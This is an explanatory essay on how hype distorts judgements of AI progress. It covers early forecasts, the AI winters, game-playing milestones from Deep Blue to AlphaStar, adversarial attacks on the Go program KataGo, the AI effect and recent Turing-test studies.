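# Why hype makes it hard to judge how close advanced AI is

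## What is meant by AI hype and AI timelines?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, translating or playing chess. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the name in a 1955 grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Since then, researchers, companies and newspapers have repeatedly announced that machines with human abilities were close. Several early announcements were wrong by decades. But neural networks, one of the ideas that experts dismissed in the meantime, now underlie the most capable systems in use.

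Hype means claims about a technology that go further than the evidence supports. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter he led for the main professional association of AI researchers, describes the essence of hype as being "beyond reality". People can hype a technology without lying. A scientist who sincerely expects thinking machines within a few years because a program can tell squares from circles is hyping the program as much as a salesman who makes the same claim without believing it. A claim that later comes true was still hype if the evidence at the time didn't support it.

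AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability. Each estimate, or timeline judgement, is usually a date or a probability by a date. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This was a good timeline judgement because it named an ability and a deadline, so anyone could check it in 1967.

Most people who judge how close advanced AI is cannot examine the systems. They see announcements, papers, demonstrations and news reports, and somebody chose what went into each. SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 MIT thesis, is an early example. It took typed English commands about coloured blocks on a simulated table, moved the blocks, and answered questions about what it had done. Textbooks reprinted its best-known dialogue for decades, but readers could not tell from the dialogue alone how it had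 been prepared or how reliably the program worked. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, 2024), a history column in Communications of the ACM, reports that Winograd later said he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program never worked reliably, even in its world of blocks.

Readers who encounter hype are likely to believe too much, but they can just as easily make the opposite mistake. After a run of disappointments, they may discount a real advance because the last few were oversold, and think they are being prudent.

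### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across many kinds of task. Simon and Allen Newell described it in 1957, though not by that name, when they predicted machines that could handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". AGI has no agreed definition or test, so the date a forecaster gives depends partly on the definition they use.

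A game-playing system is a program that people build or train to play a game. The standard example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997. It shows that a program can be far more capable at one task than it is in general.

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and often trained further to reason, use tools and follow instructions. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, whose connections change with training. GPT-4, one of the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is an example of a large language model. The linguist Emily Bender, a severe critic of the field, describes such a model in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as a system that captures how words are distributed in text and repeatedly outputs a likely next word. Her description fits the first stage of training better than the later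 ones.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. ImageNet, for instance, is a huge collection of labelled photographs, and a program scores by correctly naming what is in them. Bender objects that researchers treated the size of such collections as a stand-in for generality, and so announced progress on "visual understanding" when they had measured performance on one finite set of pictures. Given this objection, researchers need a separate argument to infer an ability from a score, though the scores still have some value.

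The harness is the software around a model during a test. It controls what information the model receives and keeps, and which tools it can use. The same model can get different scores on an arithmetic test if one harness lets it run a calculator program and another doesn't, so a score is incomplete without a description of the harness.

"AI" is the loosest term of all. Bender says it was a marketing term from the start, because McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would cover a mix of projects and appeal to a funder. Brooks borrows a comparison from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, in which a language has only the noun "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines. Almost any statement about "vehicles" in that language would be true of only a few of them. What counts as AI also changes, because people tend to stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence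 once a machine can do it (the AI effect). Phillips (1999) refers to this habit in the title of a thesis on 1980s AI start-ups, *If It Works, It's Not AI*.

### Early promises

Simon made his chess forecast on 14 November 1957, in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America. Simon and Newell (1958) published the text as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Chess was one of four things they expected within ten years. They also expected a computer to prove an important new mathematical theorem, another to write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

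They had some real evidence, but not much. Their own program found proofs of theorems. Elsewhere, a program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play chess at a basic level. Simon even warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples. Their mistake was to extrapolate from a handful of narrow programs to almost everything a mind can do. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) points out that the chess forecast came true forty years after the speech instead of ten, on vastly more powerful computers. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that reviewed the old forecasts, suggests that some AI scientists expected to find out fairly easily how the human mind works, which may have been one source of their confidence.

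In 1960 Simon went further, writing that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years", that is, before 1985. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Haigh, 2023) quotes this among the forecasts in which AI's founders "consistently and spectacularly overestimated" their methods. Such promises soon reached the cinema. The makers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* hired Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, to get the details of their thinking computer right. Haigh adds that computer scientists of the same years were also too optimistic about graphics, databases and scientific computing, but in those fields the machines eventually exceeded the forecasts.

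The perceptron had a noisier reception. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed it as a simplified model of a brain, in which a network of units learned to sort images as their connections grew stronger or weaker. On 13 July 1958 the New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* (summer 2026). A Tulsa newspaper's headline was "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and blamed it for part of other scientists' hostility towards him. He also conceded that his preliminary reports had lacked mathematical rigour, and complained that critics mistook a model of the brain for an engineering project.

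Rosenblatt was partly responsible for the headlines, though. In the summer of 1958, in *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, an article for his laboratory's bulletin, he announced that a machine would soon perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). This promise, in the first paragraph, went well beyond the model described later in the article, which needed a human trainer. Left to itself, Rosenblatt wrote, the model drifted into giving the same response to everything. Its predicted accuracy was also modest. After training on 100 squares and 100 circles, a perceptron with 100 association units on each side should give the right answer with probability 0.92 for a shape it had seen and 0.85 for a new one. Rosenblatt derived these figures from theory and was checking them by simulation on an IBM computer. The publisher of Open Book Collective's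 *Perceptron*, a 2025 history of the machine, blames the overselling on Rosenblatt as well as on his funders and the press.

Many people concluded that the perceptron was a dead end, and by the early 1980s the standard textbooks largely left neural networks out. Elaine Rich gave them two sentences in her 1983 textbook, on the ground that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met with "any degree of success". A few years later, a Bell Labs team led by Yann LeCun trained neural networks to read handwritten ZIP codes. With faster chips and data from the internet, the same family of methods developed into today's language models. Rosenblatt's claims in 1958 were hype, but anyone who took their failure as proof against the whole approach made a larger error about the future than he did.

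### The AI winters

An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI and faith in it fall sharply after promises fail. By the usual account there were two, the first of which followed two official reports. In 1966 the ALPAC committee, which American government agencies had set up to examine machine translation, found so little progress that funding for the subject collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician Sir James Lighthill reported on AI to Britain's Science Research Council. He supported industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed funding a grand science of machine intelligence that would join the two. Bender treats both reports as the point when funders lost patience with researchers who had overpromised.

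Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter at all. He notes that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify taking money away from one controversial laboratory, in Edinburgh. In the United States, funding tightened partly because Congress in 1973 barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use. Meanwhile, the AI section of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill reported to about 3,500 by the middle of 1978, growing far faster than the society as a whole. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so a few famous laboratories may well have suffered while everyone around them prospered, as Haigh acknowledges. But his figures do count against the idea that disappointed hype emptied the field.

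There is no such dispute about the late 1980s. The boom was based on expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers draw from interviews with specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, their chief promoter, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. The best-known example was XCON, which the computer manufacturer DEC used to turn customers' orders for its VAX computers into factory specifications. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a sister system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake America without massive public investment. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, began a large programme, promising Congress self-driving military vehicles, among other things.

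The phrase "AI winter" dates from the height of this boom. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case he considered unlikely, in which autonomous vehicles failed, start-ups folded, big companies lost interest and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some colleagues called this the AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and much of the rest of McDermott's scenario then came true.

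Haigh blames a bubble of hype, but the mechanism he describes is practical. Companies that bought software to replace experts found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its expert systems, and few firms could afford that. If so, DEC's savings may have been real, and the exaggeration was the claim that an ordinary customer could repeat them. Cuts to the federal budget made things worse.

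Haigh compares this with the relational database, a way of storing business records in linked tables. It too began with bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, went through impressive prototypes, won its inventors a Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and reached the market through start-ups with university ties. It became universal and made Oracle one of the most successful companies in the world. Someone reading announcements in 1984 would have had trouble telling which of the two would last. Senator's *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the expert-systems boom with the current one, notes that the busts hurt research funding as well as investors.

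### The Gartner hype cycle

The consulting firm Gartner depicts this kind of history in its hype cycle, a curve of expectations of a technology over time. The curve has five stages: a technology trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. Brooks writes, as an observation, that hype about AI has followed this general pattern. Testing the pattern would require selecting a large number of technologies at their launch, including those since forgotten, and counting how many went through all five stages.

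The cases in Haigh's columns are only a rough test of the curve, and they fit it poorly. Expert systems rose, peaked and fell, but the industry never climbed back to a plateau. Relational databases, in Haigh's account, thrived without a trough. Neural networks had several peaks: they first drew excitement in 1958, were neglected for a long time, returned briefly in the late 1980s and triumphed in the 2010s. One can make the curve fit by deciding afterwards what it should track, such as "AI" instead of "expert systems", but a curve that depends on such a choice explains very little.

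Dating a peak in advance is even harder, because a peak can be identified only once later values are known to be lower. The count of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English-language texts stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s. An analyst who had called the peak then would have been about twenty years early, because the count recovered by 1970, grew through the decade and spiked in the 1980s. In November 2024, Gartner estimated that hype about generative AI (systems that produce text or images) had just passed its peak. The five stages have no fixed lengths, so a dip in enthusiasm could mean either that the peak has just passed or that hype has paused on its way up.

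Knowing the date of the peak would help little in judging how close advanced AI is, because the curve tracks expectations, which can fall while the technology improves. By 2010 writers mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the height of the boom, but researchers had kept working on neural networks throughout, under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

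## What did victories at chess, Go and video games show about AI progress?

A match against a human champion measures an AI system's ability more directly than public expectations do, because both sides play by published rules and spectators can see who wins. Researchers have used games to demonstrate progress since the 1950s, and AI systems won genuine victories over champions between 1997 and 2019. But headlines often left out the conditions of play, and people credited the systems with abilities that no game had tested. In one case, those untested abilities were sold.

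### Deep Blue

Chess programs traditionally work by search. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It scores each resulting position with a formula called an evaluation function, then picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides choose well. Deep Blue, a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 16 chess chips in each node, searched this way at an average of 200 million positions a second, according to slides from Hot Chips, a conference on chip design. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of its builders, also credit a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmasters' games for its success.

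People supplied Deep Blue's chess knowledge. Its designers set out to put every evaluation rule from the chess books on the chip, and added rules to cover every known weakness of chess computers. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that he originally wanted to see what would happen if a chess machine ran about a thousand times faster.

Garry Kasparov won his first match against IBM's Deep Blue, in 1996, but the one game he lost made the front pages of American newspapers. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* says the publicity "more than justified" IBM's sponsorship. IBM put up $1.1 million for a rematch and prepared for it in secret. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, reports that outsiders knew only that the team had remade the chip and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to test the machine full-time. IBM's team could study decades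 of Kasparov's published games, but he knew little about the machine that beat him in 1997.

Researchers began arguing about Deep Blue's win over Kasparov at once. AAAI's 1997 workshop collection, *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, includes papers titled "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough". Chess was already losing its standing as a sign of intelligence. The doubts had some basis. Deep Blue's evaluation function was useless for anything except chess, so the win mainly showed that champion-level chess needs less general intelligence than many people had supposed.

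### Watson

According to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), IBM wanted its next challenge after Deep Blue to rival that project's popular interest but be clearly relevant to its business. The company chose *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show whose contestants buzz in to answer clues on almost any subject and lose money for wrong answers.

Given a clue, IBM's Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, often hundreds, and gathered evidence for each. One clue asked for the liquid that cushions a cell's nucleus, and the candidates included "organelle", "vacuole" and "cytoplasm". One of more than 100 scoring methods checked whether each candidate was a liquid. For "cytoplasm", it could combine a sentence describing cytoplasm as a fluid with a link between "fluid" and "liquid" that Watson had learned from other text. A trained model combined the scores into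 a confidence for each answer, and Watson buzzed only if the confidence was high enough. Answering one question could take up to two hours on a single processor core, which 2,880 cores cut to a few seconds, according to *Building Watson*, a set of slides by the project's leader (Ferrucci, 2010).

In January 2011 Watson beat two Jeopardy! champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, at IBM's research laboratory. Ferrucci (2013) recalls that the audience consisted of company executives, major clients and the project team. IBM and the show's producers had agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, and clues that the host must explain aloud. Ferrucci and colleagues had also warned beforehand that one or two games are too few to measure how well a system answers questions, because so much depends on betting and on who finds certain hidden clues. Still, AI experts called the win even more extraordinary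 than Deep Blue's, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*.

IBM was considering medical uses for Watson before the match. Ferrucci's slides describe a trial of the unaltered *Jeopardy!* system on 188 questions from a doctors' quiz. Each question described a condition and had one right answer, whereas doctors treating a patient rarely face such a clearly defined problem. Vuori (2023) notes that senior managers and the media nevertheless soon claimed that Watson's diagnoses would surpass those of the sharpest doctors.

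The product that went furthest was Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, written by reporters from the medical news outlet STAT and published in Scientific American, compared it with IBM's promises. A sales representative had said that it could find "even new approaches" to cancer care. Its recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, who entered the treatments they preferred. Watson added relevant articles but did not base its advice on them or on whether earlier patients had survived. A doctor in Florida nevertheless told his patients that it amounted to "a worldwide consultation".

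Many doctors in India and Southeast Asia said that Watson saved them time, but no independent study had tested whether it helped patients. Most of the research measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. Agreement ranged from 96 percent for some cancers in some countries to about 33 percent in an unpublished study at a Danish hospital, which then decided not to buy Watson. Even perfect agreement would show only that Watson could repeat what doctors already did. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston, spent more than three years and $60 million on its own Watson adviser before shelving it. In July 2018, according to Dark Daily, STAT reported that IBM's internal documents described some of Watson's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect".

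IBM's Watson for Oncology kept the name of the company's quiz-show system but much less of its method. It resembled the expert systems of the 1980s and, like them, took a lot of work to maintain. Its lead trainer called updating it "a struggle" and said that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Deep Blue's kind of search works poorly for Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives chess about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 moves per game, and Go about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 moves per game. These figures give very roughly 10¹²³ sequences of moves in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go.

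AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, narrowed its search with neural networks that estimated which moves were worth considering and who was likely to win from a given position. It learned first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the successful ones more probable. AlphaGo did this by playing against versions of itself, a method called self-play, and success meant winning the game. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

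AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero trained without human games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the training procedure, which is also used by KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. For any position, a network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses these numbers to explore likely continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays whole games against itself this way. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates of winning closer to the actual results. Each improvement in the network improves the next round of searches.

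The procedure produced superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). This was a much broader achievement than Deep Blue's, because nobody had to write down any chess strategy. Although the same procedure worked for all three games, DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the one that mastered Go could not play chess.

### OpenAI Five

DeepMind and OpenAI next turned to video games that professionals play for prize money. In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one "hero," try to destroy each other's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their team's units and buildings. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. It learned over ten months by playing against itself, with four-fifths of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. The engineers rewarded it for winning and for intermediate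 successes, such as collecting resources, which they chose using their knowledge of the game.

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions at Dota 2, 2–0. OpenAI announced this as the first time an AI system had beaten world champions at an esport, but the match used a cut-down version of the game. The program supported only 17 of the 117 heroes. Ten heroes take part in each match, so 17 heroes allow 19,448 different line-ups, while 117 allow about 89 trillion. OpenAI had also removed items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written rules decided the order in which heroes bought items. At every step, the program received data on everything visible to its team, while a human has to click around the map to find it.

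Berner and colleagues disclose all this. Because two games against one team are little evidence of how the program would handle unusual opponents, they also opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days. Within its restrictions, the program was very hard to beat. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, or 99.0 percent excluding the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game. Twenty-nine teams beat it, for a total of 42 losses.

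The restrictions do limit what can be concluded about the full game. Dota 2 belongs to a genre called MOBA, and *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced several further techniques specifically to train on a large pool of heroes. This suggests that adding the missing heroes was a solvable engineering problem, though not an easy one.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player runs the economy and army of one of three races. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating human games, then improved in a "league" where many versions of the program played one another. The post *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reported 5–0 wins over two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, "without any game restrictions".

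Further down, the post lists restrictions on the matches. AlphaStar could play only one race, Protoss, against the same race and on one map. TLO specialized in another race. The program read the details of all visible units directly from the game software, while a human sees one screenful at a time and has to move a camera to see the rest. When DeepMind trained a version that used the camera, MaNa beat a prototype of it. But that prototype had trained for only seven days, and DeepMind's internal ratings put the camera version almost level with the original, so the loss is weak evidence that the camera mattered.

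AlphaStar's speed was harder to compare with that of human players. DeepMind's StarCraft II program averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for the professional player MaNa and 678 for another professional, TLO, which seemed to rule out an unfair advantage. Five days after publishing its account, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* adds that a raw count doesn't measure how accurately a player clicks or whether the clicks come during a battle. It argues that superior speed and precision mostly explain the wins, while DeepMind credited better decisions. The players also had little chance to adapt because they faced a different version of the program in each game, as The Escapist pointed out.

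DeepMind did address the main complaints. In October it published a second post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), about a version that used a camera, could play all three races and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. Playing anonymously on the public server, this version ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. DeepMind again used the phrase "without any game restrictions", and this time the phrase was more justified. The result is strong evidence that AlphaStar's strategy was good even without superhuman speed. But outranking 99.8 percent of players is less impressive than beating a top professional 5–0. Few people who remembered the January headline would have noticed the change.

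### Why game skill transfers poorly

Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any contest between two opposed teams that engineers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. This is a bold claim about games, but very few other problems meet that condition. Cancer treatment, where IBM tried to use its quiz-winning system Watson, lacks almost everything that made the game-playing systems possible.

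The rules of a game stay fixed unless its publisher changes them. OpenAI was able to move its program to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG only because it had built tools to carry training over from one version to the next. Medical practice also changes, but not in clearly marked versions, as Watson's trainers discovered.

A game also ends with a clear score, which shows whether the program played well enough. A cancer patient's outcome may take years to appear and depends on much besides the treatment. Watson's trainers taught it which treatments doctors preferred, without using patient outcomes.

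A game-playing program can train in the same software it competes in, so what it learns in practice holds in the match. It can also practise almost without limit. The most experienced AlphaStar agents played up to 200 years of StarCraft, or about 10 million games, according to Vinyals and Silver, two of its developers. A hospital can't generate more patient data through self-play. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, told STAT that a hospital might have 10,000 lung cancer patients, which was "still not a very big number".

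### How simple strategies beat KataGo

Even within a single game, a program with a superhuman record can have elementary weaknesses. To look for some in the Go program KataGo, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker solely to beat a frozen copy of it, letting the attacker query KataGo's network to predict its moves. When KataGo played without search, their first attacker won 99.9 percent of games by luring it into ending the game too early. A hand-written rule could block this trick.

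They then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured all of it. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it used so much search that each move would take over an hour on a good home computer.

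Human amateurs easily beat the attacker. A Go expert on the team learned its trick by studying its games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which normally makes a professional practically unbeatable.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. The original attack almost stopped working, until Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two of their own. For the first, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused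 the weakness. The table gives the attackers' win rates. "Visits" measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and 64 are enough to make KataGo superhuman.

| Defending program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
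| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack that induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
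| Vision transformer program | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The new attack on the nine-round program, for instance, won only 4 percent of games when the program used 4,096 search visits per move. But no defence fully stopped new attackers, even though an amateur can quickly learn to spot the trap. Changing the type of network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that faces only opponents that play as it does may never learn to handle positions that such opponents avoid.

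The tests were harsh in one way, because the attackers could practise against a program that didn't change, whereas a human champion would probably change tactics after a few strange defeats. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo remains far stronger than any human in ordinary play. But it is called "superhuman" because of its results against opponents who are trying to play well, and anyone who wants to rely on a system also needs to know how it performs against opponents who aren't.

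### What the doubters got wrong

Simon and Newell's chess forecast came true thirty years late, and the program that fulfilled it had none of the wider abilities they had expected to come with it. Even someone who had correctly predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1997 could have been badly wrong about what else computers would be able to do by then.

In 2014, some experts made the opposite mistake about Go. They predicted that a program would take about ten years to beat a champion, but AlphaGo did it in two. They were off by a factor of about five, slightly more than Simon and Newell. They had good reasons to think that faster search would not be enough, but they did not foresee how much neural networks would reduce the need for search.

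Other doubters accepted the wins but underrated the methods, dismissing them as tricks that worked only in games. Reinforcement learning later became central to training language models to reason. A model makes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more probable. As in games, a computer can often mark the result and the model can practise millions of times. Game skill transfers poorly to medicine because medicine often lacks these advantages, so the methods were likely to work next in fields that have them.

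A win at a game is good evidence that a machine can do that task under the conditions of the match, and reasonable evidence that similar methods will work wherever a machine can easily get a lot of practice and success is easy to score. It is poor evidence about work that lacks these features, or about how the system behaves when someone tries to make it fail. Playing unfamiliar games well without millions of rounds of practice would be better evidence of general ability, and the later game-based test ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure roughly that.

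## Why does the definition of AI change after a success?

After Deep Blue's win, people began to see chess as less of a test of intelligence. AI researchers have complained about this pattern, called the AI effect, since about 1970. They usually accuse people who can no longer deny that a machine did something of denying that it took intelligence. The accusation is sometimes right, but a success can also show that a task needed less intelligence than everyone had assumed, and then people should change their minds.

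### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of this pattern is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler recalls that what he said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's wording is a joke about a research field that keeps losing its subject matter. Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence, and so have to find another name for whatever a machine or an animal can do.

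The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied, "That's not thinking" (quoted under the heading "The AI Effect" on the technology blog Daring Fireball, 2016). Separately, in *Machines Who Think* (2004), she described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with the problems nobody has solved. Rodney Brooks said in a Wired article of March 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to regard it as "just computation".

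Tesler blamed pride, McCorduck's paradox is about who gets the credit, and Brooks described what happens when a mystery disappears. These are different causes, and not all of them make the change of mind unreasonable.

### Some tasks need less than people thought

In *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, Bailey argues that people were right to think less of chess as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue's win. They were correcting their earlier mistake, on this view, because they had assumed that a machine would need all the abilities human players use.

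This argument depends on separate evidence that the machine lacked general ability. Deep Blue clearly lacked it, but knowing how a machine works isn't enough to show this. A complete account of how a grandmaster's neurons produce a move would not show that the grandmaster is unintelligent, so "just computation" is a poor objection unless the critic can also point to something the machine can't do.

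Bailey goes too far in also claiming that solving such a task implies nothing about progress towards general AI. If people conclude that a task didn't need general intelligence simply because a machine solved it, no series of successes could count as progress, even if a single machine achieved all of them. The claim suits a period when each system did one thing. Bailey mentioned Google's work on language understanding as a possible exception, and language models have since become the main reason to doubt the claim.

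Some critics would not accept any feat as evidence. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* starts from Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and concludes that impressive feats are to be expected and never amount to thinking. The remark is harder to apply to AlphaZero, which found strategies that nobody had written down. It would be unfair to accuse a critic like this of changing the definition of AI after a success, because he never named a feat that would count. But his position doesn't help us judge how close advanced AI is, because it is compatible with machines being able to do everything people do by next year and with their never being able to.

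### Protecting what is human

Tesler's explanation is psychological, and two Stanford psychologists, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, tested a similar claim. They had noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories sounded defensive and quickly turned to what AI could not yet do.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study that began with 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that people share with AI, such as using logic and language and recognising faces. The other ten, such as humour, morality and love, seemed distinctively human. A survey of 200 people supported this division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the shared abilities and large for the distinctive traits.

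About 800 people then took part in the main experiment. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the others read about the remarkable attributes of trees. All then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive traits higher ratings. Further experiments, which brought the total to nearly 5,000 participants, produced the same result, even when the researchers merely told people that AI was improving. One tested whether participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

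Santoro and Monin named their finding the "AI Effect", but it differs from Tesler's. If people downgrade whatever machines can do, those who read about AI should have rated logic and language as less essential to being human. The researchers predicted this, but they report that participants "only boosted" the traits they thought AI lacked. They also asked participants what makes someone human, whereas Tesler's remark was about what counts as intelligence. A more direct test would ask people how much intelligence a task takes, tell some of them that a machine can now do it, and ask again.

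The results make it plausible that people want to keep a distance from machines, though this may depend on the machine. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which people saw human employees as less human, and treated them worse, when automated agents showed social and emotional skills. Agents with abilities incompatible with being human had the opposite effect. Santoro and Monin also collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they ask whether regular users still feel threatened. McCorduck, in a contribution to the website Edge, thought the quarrel over "thinking" had mostly ended because the intellectuals who based their identity on their intelligence had grown old.

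### Techniques that lose the name

Techniques lose the label "AI" when they start to work. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems of the field, but after the programs became reliable, people began to treat them as ordinary engineering. In the Nature article *The relationship between matter and life*, Brooks (2001) complained that critics called AI and the related field of artificial life failures while airlines might be flying with turbines that artificial evolution had helped to design. He partly blamed "grandiose promises". He also thought people were disappointed because no machine seemed as present or aware as a simple animal, which better turbines would not change.

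This relabelling distorts the record, because anyone who looks up how AI has done will find mostly failures if the successes are no longer called AI. But it happens only when the name brings no advantage. After the bust of the late 1980s, researchers had good reason to call their work something else. Since ChatGPT, companies have wanted the label, even for products that barely deserve it. Relabelling therefore explains a lot about the 1990s but very little about why people were unimpressed when a language model passed the Turing test.

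### A machine passes the Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and must say which is human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell. Turing forecast that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, discusses his further prediction that people would by then speak of computers "thinking" without hesitation.

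Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began with an easier version of the Turing test, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they reported 54 percent for GPT-4 and 67 percent for real people.

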